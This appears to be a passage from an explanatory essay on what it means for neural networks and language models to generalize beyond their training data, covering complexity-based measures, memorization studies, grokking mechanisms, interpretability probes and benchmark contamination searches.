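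Chollet goes further and says that a system shows no generalization if nothing about its cases is uncertain. His examples are a noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every possibility and a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness. By this standard, a hand-written program that provably adds whole numbers of any size doesn't generalize either. That makes sense if we are asking what a learner has achieved. It would be odd to apply this standard to a learner that discovered the schoolbook method of addition from examples, because a later proof that the method is correct doesn't change how the learner found it.

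### Generalization difficulty in bits

Chollet's degrees are qualitative, and people can disagree about when a category of tasks is broad, so he adds a formula for how much generalization a task requires. The formula uses algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces s in some fixed programming language, and H(s|t) is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input.

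The formula compares two programs. The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training cases. The test solution is the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the test. Then

generalization difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) / H(test solution).

This is the share of the test solution that the training solution doesn't already supply. (Chollet's wording describes it as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula and examples make it the share left unexplained.)

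Suppose all the training sums avoid carrying, like 12 + 34, and the test consists of sums that require it, like 47 + 25. The following bit counts are invented. The shortest program that fits the training sums adds each column separately and is 200 bits long. It gives 62 for 47 + 25 because it drops the carried 1. The shortest program that passes the test is 300 bits long, and turning the first program into the second takes 90 bits of changes. The generalization difficulty is 90/300, or 30%.

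The developer-aware version also gives the program the learner's initial state, which doesn't count toward the program's length. If the developers built in a routine for carrying, the program may need only 15 bits to use it, and the difficulty falls to 5%.

Chollet uses this quantity to define intelligence. For each task, he divides the developer-aware difficulty by the sum of two other quantities. The learner's priors are the share of the test solution that its initial state supplies. Its experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, divided by the length of the test solution. Imagine two learners that both pass the carrying test:

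| | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a carrying routine | 25% | 20% | 50% | 0.36 |
| With a carrying routine | 5% | 60% | 30% | 0.06 |

The learner without the routine gets about six times the credit for the same test score. The full formula also multiplies each ratio by the skill reached and the value of the task, accounts for the chance that training succeeds, and averages over a chosen set of tasks.

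The measure doesn't always match what learners find difficult. For the original 2,000 sums, which include carrying, the shortest program that fits is probably ordinary addition or something close to it. That program also passes tests (a), (b) and (c), so their measured difficulty is about zero, but real networks fail on longer sums. Taking the learner's initial state into account doesn't help, because extra information can only lower the measured difficulty. The formula measures how far the simplest solution has to change, and a network may never have found that solution.

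Chollet accepts that his measure seems to conflict with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. He argues that the shortest program for past cases discards information that may be useful later. In his example, a learner sees that −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would get −0.1 right. But if −0.1 were false, the short rule would be right and the program that stores points would be wrong. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but it doesn't show that storing more data is better in general.

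### What prevents anyone from measuring it

No program can compute algorithmic complexity for every string. Suppose one could, and that it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. The string would then have a description far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. (If the original program were longer, we would only need a larger threshold.)

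Finding a short program puts an upper limit on a complexity, but usually nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. Difficulty is a fraction of two complexities, and upper limits on both don't limit the fraction. If the best known programs take 90 and 300 bits, the difficulty appears to be 30%. It could rise to 90% if someone found a 100-bit solution to the test, or fall to 10% if someone made the changes in 30 bits. Chollet suggests using a computable approximation. A claim about difficulty can then be tested, provided it specifies the approximation and the programming language. The language matters here as it does for Solomonoff induction. In a language with built-in addition, ordinary addition may be the shortest program even for the sums without carrying, and the difficulty of the carrying test would then drop to zero.

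The other obstacle is prior knowledge. To calculate the developer-aware difficulty, we need a complete description of the learner's initial state and of how that state helps with the task. Nobody has such a description for a child. For a language model, the examiner also has to decide when learning begins. The model's training text counts as experience if we start with the untrained network, and as prior knowledge if we start with the finished model. Experience and prior knowledge both go into the denominator, so someone has to measure the text's contribution either way.

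Chollet concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing those priors explicitly. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), assumes some basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some psychologists consider innate. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule connecting each pair and produce a missing grid exactly. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare their systems for them. This approach doesn't calculate the difficulty, but it lets an examiner ensure that the tasks are new to the developers.

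### Models trained in stages

Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. They complicate all these definitions because they have more than one training distribution. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing one training distribution with one test distribution is too coarse for these models. They define an input as out-of-distribution for a particular stage of training if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution "in some specified sense". An input is out-of-distribution for the whole model if it is out-of-distribution for at least one stage that matters for the task.

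For example, a programming question in an unusual format may resemble much of the pretraining text but nothing in the later stage that taught the model to follow instructions. If the model fails, it may have misunderstood the request despite having the knowledge to answer. Wang and colleagues also point out that different kinds of novelty need different remedies. A model can look up yesterday's news and use a calculator for a twenty-digit multiplication, but neither will help it interpret an unfamiliar type of medical image.

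The words "in some specified sense" leave the hardest choice to the user. One suggested option is to call an input out-of-distribution if its probability is below a threshold. The threshold would have to allow for length at least, because every long text is improbable. If each token has a probability of 1 in 20, a passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 10^130, however ordinary it is. The user also has to decide which stages matter before seeing the result. Otherwise, anyone could explain a failure by finding a stage in which the input was unusual.

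Wang and colleagues call a training distribution unobservable if no sample from it is available, which they say is often true of commercial models' pretraining data. Their definition is still meaningful for such a model, but outsiders can't apply it directly.

### Which kind matters

Critics can object that naming kinds of novelty replaces one vague word with a long list and leaves open which entry is important. The five axes of Hupkes and colleagues allow 2,400 combinations (4 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 5), although some can't occur in practice. A developer could test a model on many of them and report only the ones it passes.

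The usual reply is that the purpose of a claim determines which kind of novelty matters. A hospital that buys an image classifier needs to know whether it works with the hospital's own scanners. A teacher wants to know whether a pupil who can add two-digit numbers can go on to three digits. Neither needs a ranking of all possible kinds of novelty. Hupkes and colleagues likewise say that the motivation of a study determines what type of generalization is desirable.

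This is a good reply when the test matches a definite purpose, but often it doesn't. In their review, Hupkes and colleagues found that more than 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially split or entirely generated data, and they ask how informative those studies' conclusions can be about practical use.

The reply is weaker for a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues call a use "open-ended" if nobody can list in advance all the ways its cases may differ from the training data. For such a use, success on the listed kinds of difference supports a broader claim only if there is evidence that it carries over to unlisted kinds. Jeremy Howard's claim that language models can't extrapolate isn't about a particular use either, and restricting it to software designs without a close precedent would make it narrower.

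## Definitions that look at how the answer is produced

Specifying how the target cases are new leaves open how a learner gets them right. Suppose one learner has worked out ordinary addition and another has a table of all 3,249 sums in the original range. Both score 100% on test (a). The table would fail test (b), but a larger table of all 10,000 sums of numbers below 100 would pass it. For any finite test, there is a table that would pass it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however well it talked.

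On this view, "it generalizes" is a claim about what the learner has acquired, and its scores are only evidence for that claim. Testing the claim requires a way to tell stored examples from a rule. The size of the task helps in extreme cases. No computer could hold a table of the 8 × 10^39 sums of two 20-digit numbers, so a learner that adds such numbers reliably must be doing something other than looking up answers. To use the same argument for smaller tasks, we have to know how much the learner can store.

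### Memorization measured in bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures what a network has stored by how much it helps compress its training examples. If a network gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2^50, anyone who has the network can store the sentence in about 50 bits. The more the network has learned that helps predict the sentence, the fewer bits it takes.

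Some of this saving comes from general knowledge, such as grammar. To separate it out, Morris and colleagues use a reference model, which stands for the process that produced the data. They count the part of the saving that the reference model would also provide as generalization. The rest is information about particular examples, which they call unintended memorization. If the reference model gives the same sentence a probability of 1 in 2^80, the network has memorized 30 bits of it. If the reference model gives the sentence at least as high a probability as the network does, the network has memorized none of it by this measure.

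To measure how much a network can memorize, the researchers trained small transformers on data that made generalization impossible. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a sequence 704, and knowing some sequences doesn't help predict the others. As the researchers added sequences, the memorized total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A network with 6.9 million parameters memorized about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to store each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The true capacity could be higher, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

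At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text could hold about one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model can't be a table of its training text, although it may still contain some passages word for word. (The estimate assumes that a rate measured on networks of up to 20 million parameters also holds for much larger ones.)

With real text, memorization rose with the amount of data only until the data exceeded the network's capacity. Then it fell, and the networks became better at predicting new text, which they had predicted worst when the data just about filled their capacity. One explanation Morris and colleagues offer is that a network without room for each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to general patterns. With enough training data, the networks could complete training passages from their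 first 32 tokens about as often as passages they had never seen. Reciting a training text therefore doesn't prove that a model memorized it.

The definition doesn't distinguish a learner that has stored answers in a table from one that has learned a rule, however. One of Morris and colleagues' examples is a training text containing a request for 2^100 and the 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do arithmetic predicts this answer, so whatever the network has learned about it counts as generalization, even if the network has only stored the digits. Likewise, if the reference model can add, a learner with a table of 2,000 correct sums has memorized none of the answers under this definition. Only information peculiar to the training examples counts as memorized, and the fact that 17 + 28 is 45 is not peculiar to them.

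The choice of reference model also affects the result. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a model trained on a larger collection that included the examples in question. Storing a passage word for word therefore also counts as generalization if both models have done it.

### Retraining without one example

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define memorization without needing a model of the true process. An example's counterfactual memorization is the average performance on that example of models trained with it, minus the average for models trained without it. To estimate this, they took about 2 million documents from each of three text collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 hadn't.

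An announcement written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that weren't. A news story about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two near-identical posts about share options scored below 0.04, because a model that hadn't trained on one of them had usually trained on many others like it. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them hadn't learned them well.

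A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a rule. The learner that stores its 2,000 sums and ignores the order of the two numbers can still answer 17 + 28 after we remove it from the exercises. It gets the sum right whenever 28 + 17 is among them, which happens about 62% of the time. Its counterfactual memorization of the sum is thus only 38 points, even though it uses a table. If every sum appeared in a dozen different wordings, the score would be close to zero.

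Morris and colleagues' definition applies to a single trained network, while counterfactual memorization describes what a training procedure does on average, and measuring it requires training many networks. Morris and colleagues treat counterfactual memorization as a special case of their definition in which the reference is another model of the same family. Neither definition requires examining how a network computes its answer.

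### Networks that memorize first and compute later

Clock arithmetic gives the clearest view of a learned rule. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7, and there are 12,769 such sums. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains a network on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tests it on the rest. In experiments like this, a small network typically gets all its training sums right early on and most of the others wrong, as a lookup table would. Much later, without any new data, its test score climbs to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

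Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network produces its answers. It turns numbers into angles, so that adding becomes turning around a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers, the network combines their sines and cosines using identities from school trigonometry, such as

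cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

A possible answer with angle z then gets the score cos(x + y − z), which is highest for the right answer. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a small error could put a neighbour ahead. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores nearly as high at one frequency scores much lower at another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks used between three and eight frequencies. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing frequencies from the network's internal activity and observing the effect.

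They also tracked the mechanism through training. It grew gradually while the test score was still poor, and the score jumped only when training removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized solution as noise that had interfered with the general one. Someone who saw only the test scores would have concluded for much of training that the network had only memorized its examples, when it had already built much of the rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise attributes memorizing and generalizing to two families of circuits in the same network. On that view, whether the network memorizes or generalizes has no single answer, because it can contain both kinds of circuit.

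In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) used clock division to test whether a network generalizes only when it has run out of room to memorize, as the capacity figures might suggest. Their networks held only about 0.785 bits per parameter, so the figure of 3.6 isn't universal. At that rate, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store the 6,328 training answers for a 113-hour clock. Some networks slightly below the estimated size got almost everything right, which suggests they had found something more compact than a table. But many networks with room to spare also generalized immediately, without a memorizing phase.

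Song and Ye argue that how fast a network can memorize matters more than how much it can memorize. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to learn division and to memorize an equal amount of random answers. Larger networks memorized faster, and delayed generalization first appeared at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning division.

The circle appears in more than one kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a network that adds numbers shown as images. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. So no single mechanism can define what it means to have learned clock addition.

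Researchers can also overlook a mechanism, so failing to find a rule is weak evidence that there is none. Networks learn clock multiplication too, but when researchers looked for a few clean frequencies, they found all the frequencies mixed together, which suggested a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. On a seven-hour clock, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then the list repeats. If we count positions from zero, 2 is at position 2 and 4 is at position 4. These positions add up to 6, which is one full round of the list and leads back to 1. This is the correct answer, because 2 × 4 is 8, which is 1 on this clock. In this order, multiplication becomes addition, and only a few frequencies remain in the network.

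### High accuracy with and without a symbolic rule

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) studies networks that can do well on new cases without an abstract rule. In the task, a network sees an example such as "dog cat dog" followed by "sun moon", and should answer "sun" because the pattern is ABA. After "dog cat cat", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "moon". The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of these words.

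To detect a symbolic rule, Li and Webb averaged the network's internal activity at the third symbol, separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the network's activity while it processed another prompt. If the network represents "A" and "B" separately from the particular symbols, this change should make it give the answer that the other pattern requires. They call the share of prompts on which this happens the flip rate.

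With 100 symbols and two patterns, the flip rate was only 5% when the networks first reached 95% accuracy on new prompts. It was close to 100% with 500 symbols or more, and 95% with 100 symbols and ten patterns. Further training also raised the flip rate of the small-vocabulary networks sharply, long after their accuracy had levelled off, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

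In another experiment, they gave some symbols fixed roles. At the extreme, half the symbols appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B. A network can then take a shortcut. If the third symbol appears only as A, the pattern must be ABA and the answer is the fourth symbol. Otherwise, the answer is the fifth. This shortcut works on every new prompt that keeps the training roles, and the networks' accuracy on such prompts was near the maximum regardless of how many symbols had fixed roles.

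Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that symbols that had always been A became B. Networks trained with 100 symbols in fixed roles failed on these prompts, while networks with larger vocabularies still succeeded. They also measured the flip rate on reversed prompts, and it fell from 98% when no symbol had a fixed role in training to almost zero when all of them did. In this experiment, looking inside the network adds less information than it seems to, because an ordinary test with reversed roles already exposes the shortcut.

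Variety in the training data seems to matter more than the network's design. A plain network without attention, the component that lets transformers relate one token to another, also reached a flip rate of 100%. Unexpectedly, the flip rate lagged behind accuracy in a large network but not in a small one. With 50 symbols, a network of half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% by the time its accuracy levelled off. One of 86 million parameters became accurate much sooner, but its flip rate was still zero at that point and rose only after about 6.5 times as much training as it had needed to become accurate. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity to learn the statistical shortcut.

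They acknowledge that their networks reproduced only part of the mechanism that others had found in large language models, and that large models may develop differently. A low flip rate shows only that this intervention failed. The network could still contain a rule in a form that the intervention doesn't affect, as the multiplying networks did.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from inside

Jeremy Howard's critic doubted that anyone could use the label "outside" to predict failures. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, look for a warning sign in a model's internal activity before the model starts to answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. An unfamiliar input should need more features, or rarely active ones, and the description should still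 fit less well.

Their energy score adds up these signs. The first part is the description's error divided by the typical error on the training data. The second part is the sum, over all active features, of each feature's strength times log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of training examples in which the feature was active. A feature active in 1% of them has a weight of about 4.6, and one active in half of them has a weight of zero.

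Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, so that they knew for certain what was unfamiliar to it, and then gave it stories with typos. The energy score was higher for a text with typos than for a clean one 81.5% of the time when one word in five had a typo, and 99.9% of the time when four in five did. For a standard measure of the model's uncertainty, the figures were 57% and 78%. The average energy score was also higher for modern poetry than for the stories, and higher still for Shakespeare.

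The method was less accurate on the harder problem of distinguishing prompts that get the model Llama 3.1 8B to answer requests it should refuse from prompts that try to and fail. A classifier that used only the number of extra features told the two apart 67.8% of the time.

A model can get an unfamiliar input right. For example, a learner that studied numbers up to 56 may still add 72 + 15 correctly. Suresh and colleagues found that typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that more features became active as they added typos. These results are averages, so they don't show that the questions with more active features are the ones Llama will miss. The autoencoder for Llama was also trained on chat conversations rather than Llama's own training text, so extra active features may mean only that an input is unusual compared with those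 conversations.

### Turning a mechanism into a proof

A good account of a mechanism can sometimes support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run every network on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. Testing every input proves the exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the possible inputs by 64.

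The networks give larger numbers more weight and copy the number with the most weight. A 10 gets about 3.4 times the weight of a 9 and nearly 500 times that of a 5. Gross and colleagues used the networks' structure to prove that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on more varied inputs built from the same numbers. Checking the simple inputs guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3% on average and took about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation of how the networks work were shorter still, but guaranteed an accuracy of about 70%.

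The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because a proof must cover the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained. In that case, small irregularities that hardly affect the real network can add up to a large error, and some short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a major obstacle for larger networks.

Unlike the statistical bounds, these proofs involve no sampling and no probability of being wrong. But if we only want to know how accurate the network is, a random sample is more informative. With 10,000 random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality would typically put the accuracy above 98%, at 95% confidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) gives another reason to value compact proofs, which is that they can be used to grade explanations. A more accurate account of the mechanism gives a tighter bound, and a simpler account gives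 a shorter proof.

### What a mechanism can refute

Most of these mechanisms come from small networks trained on a single task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied several large language models and found a much less tidy mechanism. Most of the models' accuracy in arithmetic came from neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb, such as becoming active when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. For example, one neuron might make answers from 80 to 89 more likely, and another might make answers ending in 7 more likely. Together they would select 87, even though neither can add. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorization.

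A definition that recognizes only stored examples and rules can't classify such a model. Even schoolbook addition mixes the two, since pupils recall the single-digit sums and apply a rule only for carrying. Looking inside the learner therefore doesn't remove the vagueness that critics found in "outside the training data". We still have to decide how general a procedure must be to count as a rule.

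Another objection is that users need only the right answers. Someone who never adds numbers above 56 loses nothing by using a complete table. This objection is convincing when an examiner can sample the cases that the user will meet, because the success rate on a random sample means the same whatever the mechanism, but less so when nobody can list those cases. For example, *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how language models often answer a simplified version of a famous brainteaser with the memorized answer to the original, and suggests that these errors may be limited to similar-sounding puzzles. Knowing the mechanism could help predict how far they extend.

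Whether a learner's mechanism can refute a claim supported by good scores depends on the claim. One such claim is that a learner correctly adds any two numbers below 100. If it has answered all 10,000 sums correctly, nothing we find inside it can refute the claim about those answers. But if the examiner has tried only 50 random sums from test (b), the learner's procedure might still fail whenever both numbers are above 90. That failure would affect 81 of the test's 6,751 sums, so the sample would probably include none of them. Someone who understands the procedure can predict the failure and ask for 95 + 97. A wrong answer would refute the claim, while a right answer would show that the account of the procedure was mistaken.

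Some claims are about the procedure, such as "This network represents the pattern separately from the particular symbols." A low flip rate is evidence against that claim even if every answer is correct. The evidence is not conclusive, because the representation may have a form that the intervention misses.

Evidence about a mechanism can also weaken the support for a claim without refuting it. If we discover that a learner passed test (a) by looking up stored copies of the questions, its score is no longer a reason to think it would succeed on sums it hasn't seen, though it still might.

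## Whether the boundary of a model's training data can be drawn

The most direct way to find out whether a model could have looked up its answers is to search its training data. Most companies keep this data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo language models. Its tool OLMoTrace takes a passage written by one of these models and finds identical passages in the training text. Even with this access, it is hard to settle whether a test question lies outside the data, because an identical passage is only one kind of match.

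### Searching the data

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data by looking for shared strings of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words that a document shared with a test, and for GPT-4 it searched for runs of 50 characters. This kind of filter can catch a copied word problem about a bus that carries 17 people and picks up 28 more, but it will miss the same problem in French, or a version with a ferry and the numbers spelled out, even though a model that has stored the answer to one version already has the answer to the others.

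*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions can reach the training data in another form, including blog posts, teaching materials and practice questions in the format of the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions, online discussions and text generated by other models. Deleting the original questions does not remove any of this material.

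Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for disguised test questions, which they call semantic duplicates. A training example is a semantic duplicate if it poses the same task as the test question, poses a more general task that includes it, or supplies the idea needed to solve it. They used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They compared every test question with all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining text, then had a language model judge the closest matches.

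The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the programming competition site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that turns a list of lists into a single list. The training data contain a function that does this with different code and names, so the two texts have almost no strings in common. The researchers ran published filters from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team on the pairs they had found, and no filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

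The search also found that the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on those puzzles and has since fixed the error.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures for semantic duplicates lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. But a test question needs only one match to count as contaminated, so false matches could inflate the figures. If the judging wrongly accepted 1.4% of pairs, independently of one another, a question with 100 candidates and no true duplicate would have a 76% chance of at least one match. The researchers checked by hand and found that their first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which must have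 removed some of these errors. The result for MBPP is safer, because the judges accepted about 40% of the closest matches.

The definition is also broad. A web page that explains how to add any two whole numbers poses a more general task than 17 + 28, so it is a semantic duplicate of every sum in tests (a), (b) and (c). By this standard, no one who has read the page can show generalization by adding. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) goes further and distinguishes three levels of contamination: copies of test questions, rewordings of them, and any training examples from the same distribution as the test. At the last level, the 2,000 training sums contaminate test (a). Yet statistical learning theory defines generalization as success on new cases from the training distribution.

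To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half of a test's questions, then tested it on the originals from both halves. On MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning puzzles, accuracy on the half left out of training rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on the half used in training rose by the same amount, so the model must have learned something about this kind of puzzle and not just the answers to particular ones. Training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates changed accuracy by less than 3 points.

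The researchers call generalization shallow when it reaches other questions in the same test but not related tests. Their evidence that generalization is shallow is mixed. Practice on MuSR didn't help with another set of detective stories, but Olmo 3 was barely better than guessing on those, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. Practice on rewritten MBPP exercises raised accuracy on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so that gain wasn't shallow. Practice on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

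In a more realistic experiment, the training data included duplicates at the rate estimated from the search, 4 per 10,000 examples for each practised question. Three models trained on this data scored 10 to 11 points higher on MuSR questions they hadn't practised than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training. The search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how contamination could affect a score but doesn't measure how much of any published score comes from it.

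Searching a model's training data can disprove the claim that a question was new much more easily than it can prove it. Finding one copy of the question is enough to disprove the claim, but proving it requires a search that covers all the data and recognizes every version of the question.

### Writing all the training data

An experimenter who writes the training data doesn't have to search it to know what it contains. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) wrote their own for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, which studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained networks from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around at Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.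 Most problems required the network to carry out two operations in a row and write down the steps.

The researchers then varied the task, length and format of the problems. In the task experiments, the networks solved every problem when the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data. Networks trained on three of the four possible pairs solved 0.01% of the problems that used the fourth. When the test included an operation that never occurred in training, the networks solved none.

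That last result provides little evidence about reasoning. Training on only the first operation can't teach a network what the symbol for the second one means, just as a learner can't pass test (d) without being told what "twelve" means. The failure on the fourth pair is more informative, because the training data included each operation both as a first step and as a second step. The network wrote the right steps every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. In another experiment, networks trained on one order of the two operations were tested on the reverse order. They wrote the wrong steps but always gave the right answer, because the order of these operations doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written steps imitate patterns in the training data and aren't a chain of inferences that produces the answer.

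With a very small amount of further training, in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples used the missing kind of problem, the networks quickly learned to solve it. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that success depends on having seen similar patterns, but it fits equally well with the view that the networks had already learned nearly everything they needed.

In the length experiments, networks trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to produce four. The rule "always write four letters" fitted their training data perfectly, so the data gave no reason to prefer the intended rule. Networks trained on problems with one number of steps also failed on problems with a different number. In the format experiments, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the questions. Accuracy fell as they changed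 more symbols, and insertions reduced it most.

The paper also presents a theorem as the foundation for its account. Under the theorem, test error is at most the training error plus a term for the difference between the two distributions and a term for the sample size. The theorem omits the ln M term in the earlier bound, which allows for choosing among many hypotheses, so it works for a rule fixed in advance but not for a trained network. Suppose a learner stores 2,000 sums drawn independently from the original range and leaves all others blank. It makes no training errors, so the formula limits its error on new draws to less than 3%, at 95% confidence, but its actual error is about 54%. Even a corrected theorem would only set an upper limit on the error, so the case that networks must fail when the distribution changes rests on the experiments.

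Critics can accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to large language models. Zhao and colleagues answer that they found the same pattern in networks from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. But the large models people use also differ from these networks in the variety of their training data. Li and Webb's networks learned an abstract pattern more readily with 500 symbols than with 100, and training on related tasks with longer inputs has helped other networks add longer numbers. A network trained on two operations has seen only three examples of a pair, which gives it little from which to learn the general idea of combining operations.

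Zhao and colleagues therefore also took two models that had already learned from ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, trained them further, and found similar trends. This is a better but incomplete answer, because narrow further training may teach a model to copy a format it would otherwise have treated more flexibly. The task was also probably not new to these models. People have long used the 13-letter shift online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, so perhaps only the notation was unfamiliar. The paper acknowledges that nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can measure how far a question lies from the model's training data.

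Experiments of this kind can refute a general claim such as "any network that has learned two operations can combine them", since one failing network is enough. They can also show which change in the data caused a failure. But we can't infer from them whether a model with much more varied training will fail in the same way.

### Changing the questions

When examiners can't see the training data, they can change the test and check whether the score falls. The best-known examples use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on these than on the originals, while the strongest models did almost as well on both. Later that year, researchers at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Scores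 varied between versions and were usually lower than on the originals, and adding an irrelevant clause reduced some models' accuracy by up to 65%. Both studies tested models that are now at least about two years old, so we can't tell from them how current models would do.

If changing the numbers makes a problem no harder, a large drop in the score shows that the model's success depended on the original numbers. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. By Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, a GSM8K problem with new numbers is a semantic duplicate of the original, because the same method solves both. A model that passes GSM-Symbolic has shown that it doesn't depend on particular numbers, but it may still depend on having practised that kind of problem. (Other researchers change the alphabet in letter puzzles and compare models with people.)

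Qi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, present Scylla, a test that compares models' scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. It covers 20 tasks at five levels of complexity, and they used it on 28 models. As the tasks became more complex, the gap between the two scores first grew and then shrank, and it peaked at a higher level of complexity in larger models. Qi and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where a model relies most on behaviour that doesn't generalize.

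Some of the 28 models were versions of Claude and GPT, whose training data are private, so outsiders must rely on indirect evidence to label questions "familiar" or "unfamiliar" to those models. An examiner could ask a model to make up examples of a task and treat the kinds it produces most often as familiar. This is a reasonable guess, but what a model tends to write also depends on the later stages of its training and on the wording of the request, so it may produce kinds of examples it has never seen.

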